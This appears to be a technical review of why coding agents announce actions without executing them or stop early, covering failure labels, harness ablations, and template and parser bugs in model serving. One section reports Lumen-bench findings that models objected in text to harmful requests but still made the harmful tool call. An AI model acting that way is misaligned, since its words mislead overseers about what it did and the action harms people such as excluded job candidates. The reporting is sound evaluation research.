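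The evidence about commercial models is weaker. Among models from outside Anthropic, the thinking version of Kimi K2 had the tool-call patterns most similar to Claude's, at 82.7%. On optional tools, it even agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than Claude Opus 4.1 did. Yang and colleagues interpret this as inherited behaviour, noting that Kimi K2 was 5.8 percentage points closer to Claude than to GPT-5. But all seven non-Anthropic models in that comparison were closer to Claude, and DeepSeek R1's gap was larger, at 7.7 points, so the gaps may instead arise because GPT-5's tool-call patterns are unusual.

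The harness can also make models behave as if they had been trained alike. In a small test on 14 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and Claude on optional tools rose from 0.21 in a plain agent loop to 0.76 in OpenHands, which adds instructions such as to combine several actions. If a few instructions can produce that much agreement between models from competing companies, similar behaviour doesn't prove similar training. An evaluator who finds that two models both announce calls and stop should first check whether they had the same prompt.

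### "Gave up prematurely"

Coding benchmarks usually apply broader labels, which describe why a whole run failed. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, gave agents 48 tasks, each of which requires updating a Python project from one release to the next. The reference solutions change about 21 files on average. GPT-5 mini read the failed runs of several models in the SWE-agent harness and assigned each run one of seven labels:

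- syntax error
- incorrect implementation
- instruction following, for an agent that misread or ignored the requirements
- tool use
- stuck in a loop
- gave up prematurely, for an agent that stopped or declared failure "while reasonable next steps remain"
- other

The types of failure differed by model family. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures were labeled as instruction-following failures, and few involved syntax or tools. Its smaller versions had more trouble with implementation, tools and syntax. The older OpenAI models, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, were more likely to loop or stop early. Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b mostly implemented the changes incorrectly, while DeepSeek R1 often got stuck in loops or failed in execution. GLM-4.5's failures were spread more evenly.

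The finding for GPT-4.1 fits OpenAI's decision to give that model a persistence reminder. GPT-5's result seems harder to reconcile with NL2Repo-Bench, where it rarely called the finish tool, but the harness may explain part of the difference. SWE-agent prompts the model again when an action is missing, so a single announcement seldom ends the run. The samples are also small. GPT-4.1 failed 43 of the 48 tasks in SWE-agent, so relabelling one failure would change a category's share by more than two percentage points.

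Because each run gets only one label, the judge must choose the most fundamental cause. If an agent makes a wrong edit, says it will test it and then stops, the run could be labeled an incorrect implementation, and the statistics would not include the unexecuted test. The analysis also covers only one of the study's two harnesses. GLM-4.7 solved 19 tasks in SWE-agent but only two in OpenHands, and the labels can't show whether early stopping in OpenHands contributed to this gap.

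### "Premature termination" and a run of four turns

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that carry out a research project from hypothesis to written report. Eight models attempted 100 tasks each, and the 800 runs averaged 92 steps. The researchers identified 45 kinds of failure, and a run can have any number of them.

In one example of premature termination, Qwen3.7-Max ended its run after four turns and about 65 seconds, out of a time budget of four hours. The prompt had told the agent to work through six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing its own report. The agent wrote a hypothesis, an alternative it had rejected and a criterion for falsification. It then announced that it was stopping and ended with "Ready for your next instruction". It had written no code and scored zero.

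This is an almost pure hand-back. The model had permission to continue and plenty of time, and nothing had gone wrong. Fei and colleagues define premature termination as giving up "at the first sign of execution friction", but this agent had not tried to execute anything, so their judge evidently applied the label more broadly than the definition suggests.

| Model | Harness | Runs with premature termination, out of 100 |
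|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 13 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |

Overall, the judge found premature termination in 129 runs, or 16%. The range from 6 to 23 among the six models in Claude Code suggests that the model matters. But Anthropic develops both Claude Code and the two models that did best in it, so the other models may have been at a disadvantage. GPT-5 mini's high figure could come from the model or from its harness. Fei and colleagues conclude that the failure patterns they found come from the models, because the patterns recur in all eight combinations. However, no model ran in more than one harness, so the study can't separate the effect of the model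 from that of the harness.

The 129 runs also leave out some unexecuted announcements, which appear under other labels. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max started its forecasting models in the background, then ended its turn by saying that it would check the results "as soon as they complete" and asking what the user would like it to focus on next. The harness killed the job. This is a clear unexecuted announcement, but Fei and colleagues list it as one of 96 runs with an "environment interaction failure". Claude Sonnet 5 made a related mistake when it started training a model and relied on a scheduled wake-up that never came. That run is labelled an "engineering delivery failure", along with runs that delivered broken scripts or corrupted files.

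### One transcript under three schemes

Suppose the harness in the leap-day example ends the run after response B, which announces an action but contains no tool call. The table applies the published definitions to this transcript and to three variations.

| End of the run | Yang and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll run the tests now." The edit is wrong. | Omission | Gave up prematurely, or incorrect implementation | Premature termination |
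| "I'll run the tests now." The edit is right. | Omission | No label, because the task is solved | Probably premature termination |
| "Should I run the tests?" The edit is wrong. | Consistent | Gave up prematurely, or incorrect implementation | Premature termination, or environment interaction failure |
| The agent starts the tests and writes "I'll check the results when they finish." The edit is wrong. | Omission | Gave up prematurely, or incorrect implementation | Environment interaction failure |

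Only the omission label depends directly on a mismatch between what the agent says and the calls it makes, and it applies whether or not the edit is correct. But it doesn't cover runs in which the agent returns control without promising to do anything. Even the four-turn run by Qwen3.7-Max would count as consistent if judged by its closing message, because "Ready for your next instruction" doesn't announce a call. An evaluator who wants to count both failures needs one label for broken promises and another for returning control while work remains.

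### How reliable the judges are

None of the three studies reports how accurately its judge detects the failure it is meant to identify. Le and colleagues leave the comparison with human labels to future work. Yang and colleagues compared their judge with DeepSeek-V3 on 50 pairs of passages. The two gave the same similarity score in 46% of cases and scores within one point in 94%. When Gemini scored the same material twice at its default setting, it repeated its score only 54% of the time. This level of agreement may be good enough for ranking models by their average similarity, but it doesn't show whether the judge can identify an omission.

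Fei and colleagues provide the best validation. Three experts labelled 50 runs, revising the categories over five rounds until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. The judge, an agent built on Claude Opus 5 that could execute code and open the files each run had produced, agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.75. The same model reached only 0.53 when it read the transcript in a single call, so access to the files and a detailed procedure made a large difference.

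Across all 45 categories, 85.4% of the judge's failure reports were correct, and it found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked. If both rates held for premature termination, about 110 of the 129 reported cases would be genuine, and the judge would have missed another 26. The true total would be 136, close to the number reported, but many individual runs would have the wrong label. The error rate could be higher for premature termination, since Fei and colleagues warn that the group of failures it belongs to is harder to judge than those that leave evidence in files. Their procedure also normally rejects an analysis with fewer than 28 issues and has the judge look for more, which may encourage it to report doubtful ones.

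A program could do part of this work. The transcript records which calls occurred, so the judge would only need to decide whether a message declares an action and which one. The program could then search the rest of the run for a matching call. The share of declarations without a match would be the omission rate. Calls made only after a user's reply should be counted separately, since the agent did act but needed prompting.

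### Refusing in words while making the call

Agents also show the opposite mismatch, objecting to an action and executing it anyway. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary tools and harmful workplace requests in five languages, such as configuring a hiring filter to show only male candidates. Out of 194,400 trials, a program found 16,822 with a call that could change something and had at least one meaningful argument. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as a judge, then read the request, the model's text and the calls, and found a refusal or an ethical objection alongside a harmful call in 8.57% of these cases, or about 1,440. An evaluator who read only the text would count many of these responses as safe. Judges from other providers also found such cases but disagreed on how many there were, so the exact share is uncertain. One of the researchers also labelled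 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with only two-thirds of those the judge had put in this category.

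## Removing tools and planning: a controlled study of harness design

Fei and colleagues ran each model in only one harness, so they could not tell whether early stops came from the model or the harness. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the tasks and the agent loop fixed and removed one part of the harness at a time. For the smallest of their four models, removing either the planning tool or most of the other tools more than doubled the share of runs that ended before the agent had edited anything.

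### A harness with removable parts

Fan and colleagues wrote their own harness. The complete version gives the model a shell, a planning tool, and seven dedicated tools that read, write, edit, list and search files or fetch web pages. Standing instructions tell the model to begin any task of about three or more steps by calling the planning tool with a list of steps, and a reminder repeats this on the first turn. Before every later turn, the harness shows the model its current plan.

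The study includes two ablations, experiments that remove a component to measure its effect. The no-planning setting removes the planning tool along with its instructions and reminders. The shell-only setting keeps the planning tool but removes the seven dedicated tools, so the agent has to read, search and edit files with shell commands.

Fan and colleagues also compared five strategies for handling a conversation that outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The first is no context management, so the run ends in an error. The other four shorten old tool outputs, shorten them but let the model recall the originals, summarise old messages, or combine these methods. They tested all five strategies with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, but ran the two ablations only with the largest window and the combined strategy, for a total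 of 22 settings per pairing of a model and a benchmark.

The models were Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each model attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 once per setting, with up to 300 steps per run. There were 176 settings in total.

### Measuring where a run stopped

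For every SWE-bench issue that an agent failed to resolve, GPT-5.5 judged which was the earliest stage the agent had not completed correctly: finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the patch or verifying it. GPT-5.5 based this judgment on the issue, the agent's patch, the last part of the trajectory and the list of files that the reference solution changes.

The termination statistics cover all runs, including successful ones. GPT-5.5 labelled each turn by its main purpose, such as localising the bug, fixing it or verifying the fix. Fan and colleagues count a run with no "fix" turn as ending without an edit. They also count it as stalled at localisation if it contains only localising and miscellaneous turns.

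The judge's instructions count a turn as a fix only if the edit resolves the bug. The judge evidently applied this rule loosely, since 31.8% of the 550B model's runs in the complete harness failed despite containing a turn it labeled a fix. A literal reading would have excluded every wrong edit and inflated the number of runs counted as having no fix.

Three people checked 15,610 labels in 200 trajectories and agreed with about 94% of them. Only 50 of those labels were failure stages, so there is less evidence that the stage judge is accurate, although agreement on them was also high (87.5% to 100%, depending on the person).

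### Nemotron-3 30B

The smallest model changed the most in both ablations. These are its results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Nemotron-3 30B | Complete harness | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Failed at finding the file, as a share of unresolved runs | 56.3% | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Ended without an edit, as a share of all runs | 27.8% | 68.6% | 75.4% |
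| Stalled at localisation, as a share of all runs | 10.4% | 58.4% | 47.6% |
| Median length in turns | 40 | 5 | 10 |

The failure-stage percentages understate the change because they are shares of unresolved runs, which rose from 374 with the complete harness to 432 without planning and 449 with only the shell. Of the 500 runs in each configuration, about 211 failed at finding the file with the complete harness, 319 without planning and 344 with only the shell.

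The runs in which the agent failed to find the right file were not always the ones that ended without an edit. With the complete harness, the agent failed to find the right file in 211 runs, but 139 runs ended without an edit, so in at least 72 runs it must have edited a different file. Without planning, 343 runs ended without an edit, while the agent failed to find the right file in 319, so in at least 24 runs it must have found the right file and stopped before changing it.

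With planning, the agent made an edit in 204 more runs but resolved only 58 more issues. Early stopping therefore explains part of the agent's low score without planning, but most of the runs that planning kept from stopping early still failed.

On Terminal-Bench, planning made much less difference to early stopping. With the complete harness, 8.3% of runs ended before the agent had written any code, compared with 10.7% without planning, a difference of about two tasks. With only the shell, 22.5% did.

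### The larger models

Among the larger models, only Mistral stopped early much more often after an ablation, and only when it lost the dedicated tools:

| SWE-bench runs that ended without an edit | Complete harness | No planning | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 27.8% | 68.6% | 75.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 24.4% | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 32.8% |

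The 120B model stopped before editing more often with planning than without it, but the difference may be due to chance. With planning and all the tools, the rate ranged from 16.6% to 24.4% across the five context strategies, even though the choice of strategy matters little with such a large context window. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated the runs unchanged. They found that switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as repeating a run did, except for particular pairings of model and harness. A difference of a few points in a study that ran each task once is therefore weak evidence, but the 30B model's increase of about 40 points is far larger.

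For the 550B model, planning shortened the median run from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model ran fewer checks after an edit. Planning also cut the cost by about 30%, while the share of issues resolved fell by two percentage points. It made the strongest Nemotron stop sooner but the weakest model stop later.

With the complete harness, Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models, 68.6%, but it fell to 45.4% with only the shell. On Terminal-Bench, removing the dedicated tools raised its score from 37.1% to 43.8% and halved the share of runs that ended before it had written any code. With all the tools available, Mistral used the shell for 72% of its work on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench. Removing the other tools apparently hurts a model on tasks where it relies on them, even if it otherwise scores well.

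Fan and colleagues conclude that dedicated tools help models with weak shell skills. Familiarity with the harness may matter just as much. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, Zarzycki (2026) ran the 30B Nemotron in five harnesses on 413 issues from SWE-bench-Live, another benchmark of real repository issues. The model resolved 14 issues in Codex CLI but 89 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a shell. Its training data included trajectories from mini-SWE-agent, though the two harnesses also have different stopping rules, which could also explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on NL2Repo-Bench can't be used to argue that the harness matters little for this model.

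### Text, explicit finishes or errors?

Fan and colleagues don't report how many of the early stops were text-only turns. Few of the stops could have been calls to a finishing tool, because the paper's list of tools has no equivalent of "finish" or "submit". The researchers prompt the model to write a short summary when the task is done.

Errors also probably don't explain most of the short runs without planning. The harness returns tool errors to the model and ends a run for repetition only after eight identical failing calls. No run overflowed the context window under the combined strategy, and five turns is far below the 300-step limit. Most of these runs therefore probably ended with a response that contained no call the harness could execute. The standard loop in LangChain's *create_agent* stops in this case. Fan and colleagues built their harness on LangGraph, a library from the same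 company, but don't state their stopping rule. Even if their rule is the same, the final text could have been an announcement, a question, a false report of success or a malformed call.

With only a shell available, 66% of the 30B model's Terminal-Bench runs ended after it called tools that the harness no longer offered, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The model wrote a call in these runs rather than only announcing one, so they are a different failure from announcing an action without executing it. Fan and colleagues attribute the calls to patterns the model had learned in training.

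It is less clear why such a call ended the run instead of producing an error message. One possible reason is that SGLang, the software that served the models, drops calls to unknown tools by default, according to its *environment variables* reference page. If Fan and colleagues kept that default, their harness would have received a response with no call and might have treated it as the agent's final message. They don't mention the setting, so this is unconfirmed.

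The same model can also stop without any sign of an attempted call. In Codex CLI, it executed an action on only 155 of 412 tasks. Zarzycki examined 56 of the runs with no executed action, all on issues that the model had resolved in mini-SWE-agent. In 55 of them, the log contains no tool request. A call lost in the serving software could leave the same record, but most of these runs more likely ended with a text-only turn.

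Zarzycki also ran the model in a version of DeepSeek's harness that requires a tool call in the first response. The model acted on 406 of the 412 tasks but left a patch on only 152.

### What the ablations can and can't establish

Because Fan and colleagues changed only one component at a time, their results are good evidence that removing planning caused the 30B model to stop before editing more often. They don't show which part of planning was responsible. The planning instructions require a tool call before anything else, which may help in the same way as DeepSeek's required first call. The model also sees a list of unfinished steps before every turn, much like a repeated persistence instruction. Unlike a continue message, this list reaches the model before it has stopped. Testing the model with the first-turn requirement but without the repeated plan would help separate these effects.

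The shell-only setting also changes more than the tools. It changes the instructions, removes the automatic check for errors after an edit, and stops the harness from enforcing the rule that an agent must read a file before changing it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole interface, not of the number of tools.

Neither of the study's measures counts unexecuted announcements. In the leap-day example, the agent has already edited the right file when it promises to run the tests and stops. If the edit is wrong, the judge would probably record a failure in writing the patch, and the termination statistics would show that the agent made an edit, but neither would show the missing test run. An agent that searches the wrong directory for 300 steps also fails at the same stage as one that writes "I'll open the parser now" and stops on its first turn.

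The model is not always the cause of an early stop. With a 32,000-token window and no context management, most SWE-bench runs ended while the agent was still locating the bug, largely because the conversation overflowed the window. The 550B model resolved 6.4% of the issues in this setting and 55.6% with the combined strategy.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often agents announce actions without executing them. In 300 runs on Terminal-Bench Pro, it counts "no-action turns", in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command. This count would include response B in the leap-day example, but also turns that only repeat an old command, so text-only turns would still need a separate count.

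The 30B result may not hold for frontier models. The 550B model ended without an edit in at most 2.4% of its SWE-bench runs in the complete harness and both ablations, so neither planning nor tools could lower that rate much. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a similar planning tool to mini-SWE-agent and tested it with two stronger models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The average number of steps changed by less than 2%, whereas planning almost quadrupled the 30B model's average number of turns on SWE-bench. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues used ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole program. Also, mini-SWE-agent doesn't normally end a run on a text-only turn, so planning may have had few early stops to prevent.

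The harness still matters as models improve, but its effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that the advantage of OpenCode, a more elaborate harness, over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 percentage points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. But on ProgramBench, only the strongest models consistently benefited from OpenCode.

Fan and colleagues' statistics would also miss most of the late stops that Anthropic describes in Claude Fable 5, because the agent will usually have edited something by then. The 550B model's low figures therefore mean that it rarely stops before its first edit, but they don't measure how often it announces a later step and stops.

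## Tool calls lost between the model and the harness: Kimi K2

The software serving Nemotron-3 30B may have dropped the model's calls to tools that its harness no longer offered, but nobody has confirmed this. Developers working with Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did trace lost calls to their causes. The model had written some of the calls, and it would probably have written others if the software had given it a correct prompt. In both cases, the harness received text and an ordinary stop reason, as if the model had announced an action and stopped.

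### From messages to tokens and back

A harness sends messages and tool definitions, but a language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. The serving software therefore joins the messages and definitions with a chat template, a small script that comes with the model. The template puts special markers around each message and adds a marker at the end to open the assistant's turn. To call a tool, Kimi K2 writes a marker that opens a section of calls, an ID that contains the tool's name, and the arguments in JSON, with more markers between and after them.

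A parser then searches the output for these markers and converts the call into structured data. As Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API to Complete Tool Calls* explains, the response has a "tool_calls" field that lists each call's ID, tool name and arguments. The harness can recognise such a response by its "finish_reason", this interface's name for the stop reason. The value is "tool_calls" after a call and "stop" after an ordinary end of turn. In the leap-day example, the path looks like this:

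```
Harness    sends the conversation and the definition of the shell tool
Template   turns them into tokens, ending with the assistant marker
Model      writes "I'll run the tests now." and a marked-up pytest call
Parser     moves the call into the tool_calls field
Harness    runs pytest
```

If the template leaves out a marker, the model may never write the call. If the parser loses the call, the harness may receive only the sentence and the value "stop", which is response B.

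Sometimes the user can see the lost call in the response. CaryH, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran Kimi K2 in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and got the whole tool call back as text, including its markers. In the forum thread *Kimi K2 Thinking with deepagents*, a developer using a later version of the model on Amazon's Bedrock service reports that the agent usually left its loop early with the stop reason "end_turn", even though the response contained a tool call. The developer guessed that the model's output format was responsible, and a reply suggested that LangChain's Amazon integration might not be able to parse it.

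### Three faults in vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is a developer's account of finding out why Kimi K2 called so few tools in vLLM 0.11.0. The developer ran Kimi K2-0905, an updated version of the model, on 4,000 test requests from Moonshot. Moonshot's own service had responded to these requests with 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. vLLM returned 248, of which 218 were valid. It also returned 1,026 more ordinary stops than Moonshot's service did, which is almost exactly the number of missing calls.

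Most of the failures occurred because the prompt lacked the final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi K2's template adds this marker only if the software sets the option "add_generation_prompt". For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's template function explicitly names. Kimi K2's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a structured reply. The developer found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to an endpoint that accepts raw text, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then declared the option explicitly, and the developer proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard options through.

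Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. If a message contains only a call, its text is an empty string. vLLM converted this string into its standard internal format, a list with one empty text item. The template was written for strings, so it printed the list into the prompt as code, brackets included, just before the earlier call. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

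The remaining fault was in vLLM's parser, which discarded calls that the model had written. Kimi K2's call IDs should look like "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". The parser split the ID at the full stop to find the tool's name, so an ID without a full stop raised an error and vLLM discarded the entire call. According to Moonshot, the model often picks up the short form from earlier calls in the conversation that came from another system. Moonshot's service renames all earlier IDs before the model reads them, and Moonshot recommends that other providers do the same. The developer also proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM.

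| Kimi K2-0905 on 4,000 requests | Tool calls | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 |
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |

(The text of the post gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, while its table gives 1,007. Either figure is more than four times the original 218.)

After the fixes, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed successfully. The responses counted before the fixes also add up to 3,997, so an operator who monitored only failed requests would have missed the problem.

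Many of the remaining invalid calls named tools, such as an image generator, that appeared earlier in the conversation but not in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer". It uses constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens the model can choose, so that the model can call only the tools in the current request. vLLM lacked this feature at the time. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that version 0.31 added it, allowing the newer Kimi and DeepSeek models to produce calls that always match the tool definitions.

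### A controlled test of templates and parsers

The vLLM post doesn't give a count after each fix, so it can't show how many calls each fault cost. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, separated the effects of template and parser in a controlled test of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. vLLM's documentation recommends a general configuration for the whole Qwen2.5 family, while a community developer had written a template and parser specifically for the Coder models. Wang and Sang tried all four combinations on 200 requests from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, and counted the responses in which the parser found a call:

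| | General template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| **General parser** | 0 | 0 |
| **Coder parser** | 0 | 196 |

Replacing only one component recovered no calls, so a developer who tried the new parser alone might wrongly have ruled out the old one as a cause. The general parser didn't cover the format the model was using for its calls, though it had no bug. Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 saved responses from their experiments and found none that the configured parser should have accepted but didn't. With the general configuration, 166 of the 200 responses contained a recognisable call in JSON, and vLLM reported none of them. On BFCL's set of simple Python functions, the same model scored 0.00 with the general configuration and 0.96 with the Coder one.

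The fault also hid a difference between models. On a set of coding problems, vLLM reported no tool calls for any of five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder in the general configuration, but the number of responses with an apparent call to the test runner rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest.

Restoring lost calls doesn't necessarily solve more tasks. On 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the 7B model in the general configuration produced 789 turns that seemed to contain a call, but the software executed no calls. With the Coder configuration, the software executed 636 calls, and the number of tasks in which the agent used a tool rose from 0 to 103. The number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance.

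A parser that loses calls could also teach a model to stop calling tools if developers use it during training, because the model's calls would never succeed. Wang and Sang tested this by training the 7B model twice, for 150 steps each time, with different parsers. The software executed 10 calls in the run with the broken parser and 16,844 in the other. Afterwards, the model trained with the broken parser called the test tool on 50 of 542 coding problems, and the other model called it on 47. This is some evidence that a parser fault in training doesn't teach a model to stop calling tools, but it comes from a single short experiment.

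### How Moonshot compares providers

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Many companies sell access to it, each using its own serving software. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the source of the 4,000 requests in the vLLM test, measures how closely these providers reproduce Moonshot's own service. It sends each provider the same conversations and tool definitions, then compares each response with Moonshot's.

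The main measure, trigger similarity, is an F1 score on the decision to call a tool. A true positive (TP) is a request for which both services call a tool. A false positive (FP) is one for which only the provider does, and a false negative (FN) one for which only Moonshot's service does. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that match, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider reproduces. F1 is their harmonic mean:

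precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that out of 100 requests, Moonshot's service calls a tool for 40, a provider calls one for 30, and both call one for 24. Precision is 80% (24/30), recall is 60% (24/40), and F1 is about 69%. The provider misses 16 calls and adds 6. The 54 requests for which neither service calls a tool don't affect the score.

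Schema accuracy is the share of the provider's calls whose content matches the tool's definition. If 27 of the 30 calls in the example match, schema accuracy is 90%. It covers only calls that reach the client, so a provider could lose half its calls and still score 100%.

Because the model's output is partly random, even Moonshot's own service gives different results from run to run. In repeated runs with Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it responds, the service's trigger similarity to its own earlier responses averaged 76%, and Moonshot set the threshold for providers at 73%. For K2-0905, the average was 84% and the threshold is 80%. After the fixes, vLLM scored 83.6%, about the same as the service's average similarity to its own earlier responses.

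The table shows some of Moonshot's results from 15 November 2025.

| Model and provider | Trigger similarity | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot | Baseline | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Fireworks | At least 73% | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Together | At least 73% | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking, NovitaAI | 72.2% | 1,778 | 96.5% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 68.1% | 3,657 | 83.1% |
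| K2-0905, Moonshot | Baseline | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2-0905, Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2-0905, Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

NovitaAI and Chutes were the only providers below the threshold for K2 Thinking, and Groq and Nebius were the only ones below it for K2-0905. A low score could reflect either extra calls or missing ones. The F1 scores and call counts imply that Chutes reproduced about 1,910 of Moonshot's 1,958 calls but added more than 1,700 others, while Nebius reproduced only about 485 of 1,274. Groq missed more than a third of Moonshot's calls, although every call it returned was valid.

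The verifier doesn't check whether a response without a call is an unexecuted announcement, a question or an ordinary answer. Its requests are short for coding work. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation using the published half of the requests, puts their average length at about 4,300 characters. A provider could therefore pass and still lose calls late in a long session. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells access to the model and uses its own service as the standard. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes that service alongside the benchmark.

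OpenRouter's data on its providers supports the main finding. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) reports that tool-call rates for the same model vary between providers much more than standard benchmarks suggest, including for Kimi K2. In *Auto Exacto*, Oliva (2026) attributes such differences more often to parsers than to quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Moonshot had prepared changes to vLLM and SGLang before Kimi K2's release, but Oliva says getting tool calls right still took weeks.

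In 2026, Moonshot AI released a broader test suite alongside Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users reported came from wrong settings for sampling, the process by which the model randomly chooses tokens. The suite therefore first checks that the provider enforces the right settings. It then runs the tool-call test, two tests with images, a mathematics test with long outputs, and SWE-bench. Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench part because it depends on a sandbox. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

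### Responses that ended during thinking

Fireworks, which passed the verifier's test for K2 Thinking, later ran into a different fault with Kimi K2.5. Its *The Benchmark Gap* reports that on some requests that needed a tool, the model produced the token that ends a response while it was still thinking, before it reached the call. The client received part of the reasoning, or nothing useful, with no tool call and a finish reason of "stop" or "length". Fireworks says this happened about 1% of the time, apparently a rough estimate.

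Fireworks fixed the fault by banning the end token and other special tokens during the thinking phase. According to Fireworks, Moonshot's own service has a similar restriction, so Moonshot's customers don't encounter the problem. The fault is therefore hard to assign to either the model or the software. A developer who compared the two providers before the fix would have blamed Fireworks, although the model itself had ended the response and Fireworks' software had passed on what the model wrote.

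Another fault at Fireworks resembled the empty-message fault in vLLM. Some clients resend earlier messages with a null value for the model's reasoning, and the template turned this value into the word "None" in the prompt. Tool calls then became less reliable in long conversations. Fireworks now removes the null field before applying the template. On launch day, an overloaded gateway also returned empty responses with a success status code, so clients didn't retry the requests.

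Fireworks still saw unstable output when K2.5 combined thinking with tool calls, and believed the model itself was responsible. Fireworks pointed out that the verifier's tool-call test ran only with thinking off.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: no clear cause

The cause is much harder to find when only the vendor can inspect the model's raw output. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro ending the turn when it tries calling a tool*, a developer describes an agent that stopped without an error whenever it was about to use a tool named "code". Its "command" tool worked consistently. Gemini could call "code" if another model had already called it in the same conversation, and usually could if it had called "command" first.

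Other Gemini users reported empty responses after a tool result, or reasoning that included a plan to use a tool, followed by an empty string and the finish reason "stop". Retrying sometimes produced the call. These users had different libraries, and one was running Google's example code, so a bug in a single library can't explain all the reports. A Google employee working on a coding agent had the same trouble with Gemini but not with Claude.

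This suggests that the fault lay with the model or Google's serving software, but doesn't show which. An earlier successful call could help because the model imitates it, or because it changes the prompt in a way that avoids a template fault. A retry could succeed because the model only sometimes omits the call, or because the parser fails only on some outputs. Google's staff replied that it "definitely seems to be a bug" and asked for logs, but the thread doesn't include a cause or a fix.

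Some users tried a setting that forces the model to call a tool in every response. One recommended combining it with a tool for messaging the user. Another found that the model called tools far too often with the setting on. Even if the setting had worked every time, it would not have identified the cause, because it can change what the model writes.

### Separating model faults from serving faults

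A benchmarker who controls the serving software can settle most cases by saving, for every response, the prompt after the template has processed it and the model's raw output before parsing. For the most subtle faults, the vLLM post recommends comparing exact token IDs.

| Saved prompt | Raw output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | No call | Chat template or message conversion |
| Correct | A complete call that the harness never received | Parser |
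| Correct | An announcement followed by the end token | Model or sampling settings |
| Correct | The end token during thinking | Model, without a restriction that the vendor's service may apply |

Researchers can also use saved output to correct a result without rerunning the model. Wang and Sang applied a new extraction program to 100 BFCL responses that had scored zero. It recovered 97 calls that matched the tool definitions, and 92 of them passed BFCL's official check.

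A benchmarker who can't see the raw output can replay the same requests several times through each of several providers. If one provider returns far fewer tool calls than the others, and the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, its serving software is the likely cause. If all of them stop at the same point, the model is the more likely cause, although providers often use the same software and could share its faults.

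Wang and Sang also provide a short script to run before an evaluation. It sends a request that should produce a tool call and checks the tool's name and arguments, then repeats the request with a setting that requires a call. If the call appears only in the second response, either the model did not generate it the first time or the normal parser lost it, and the raw output can show which. A configuration that passes may still fail on harder tasks.

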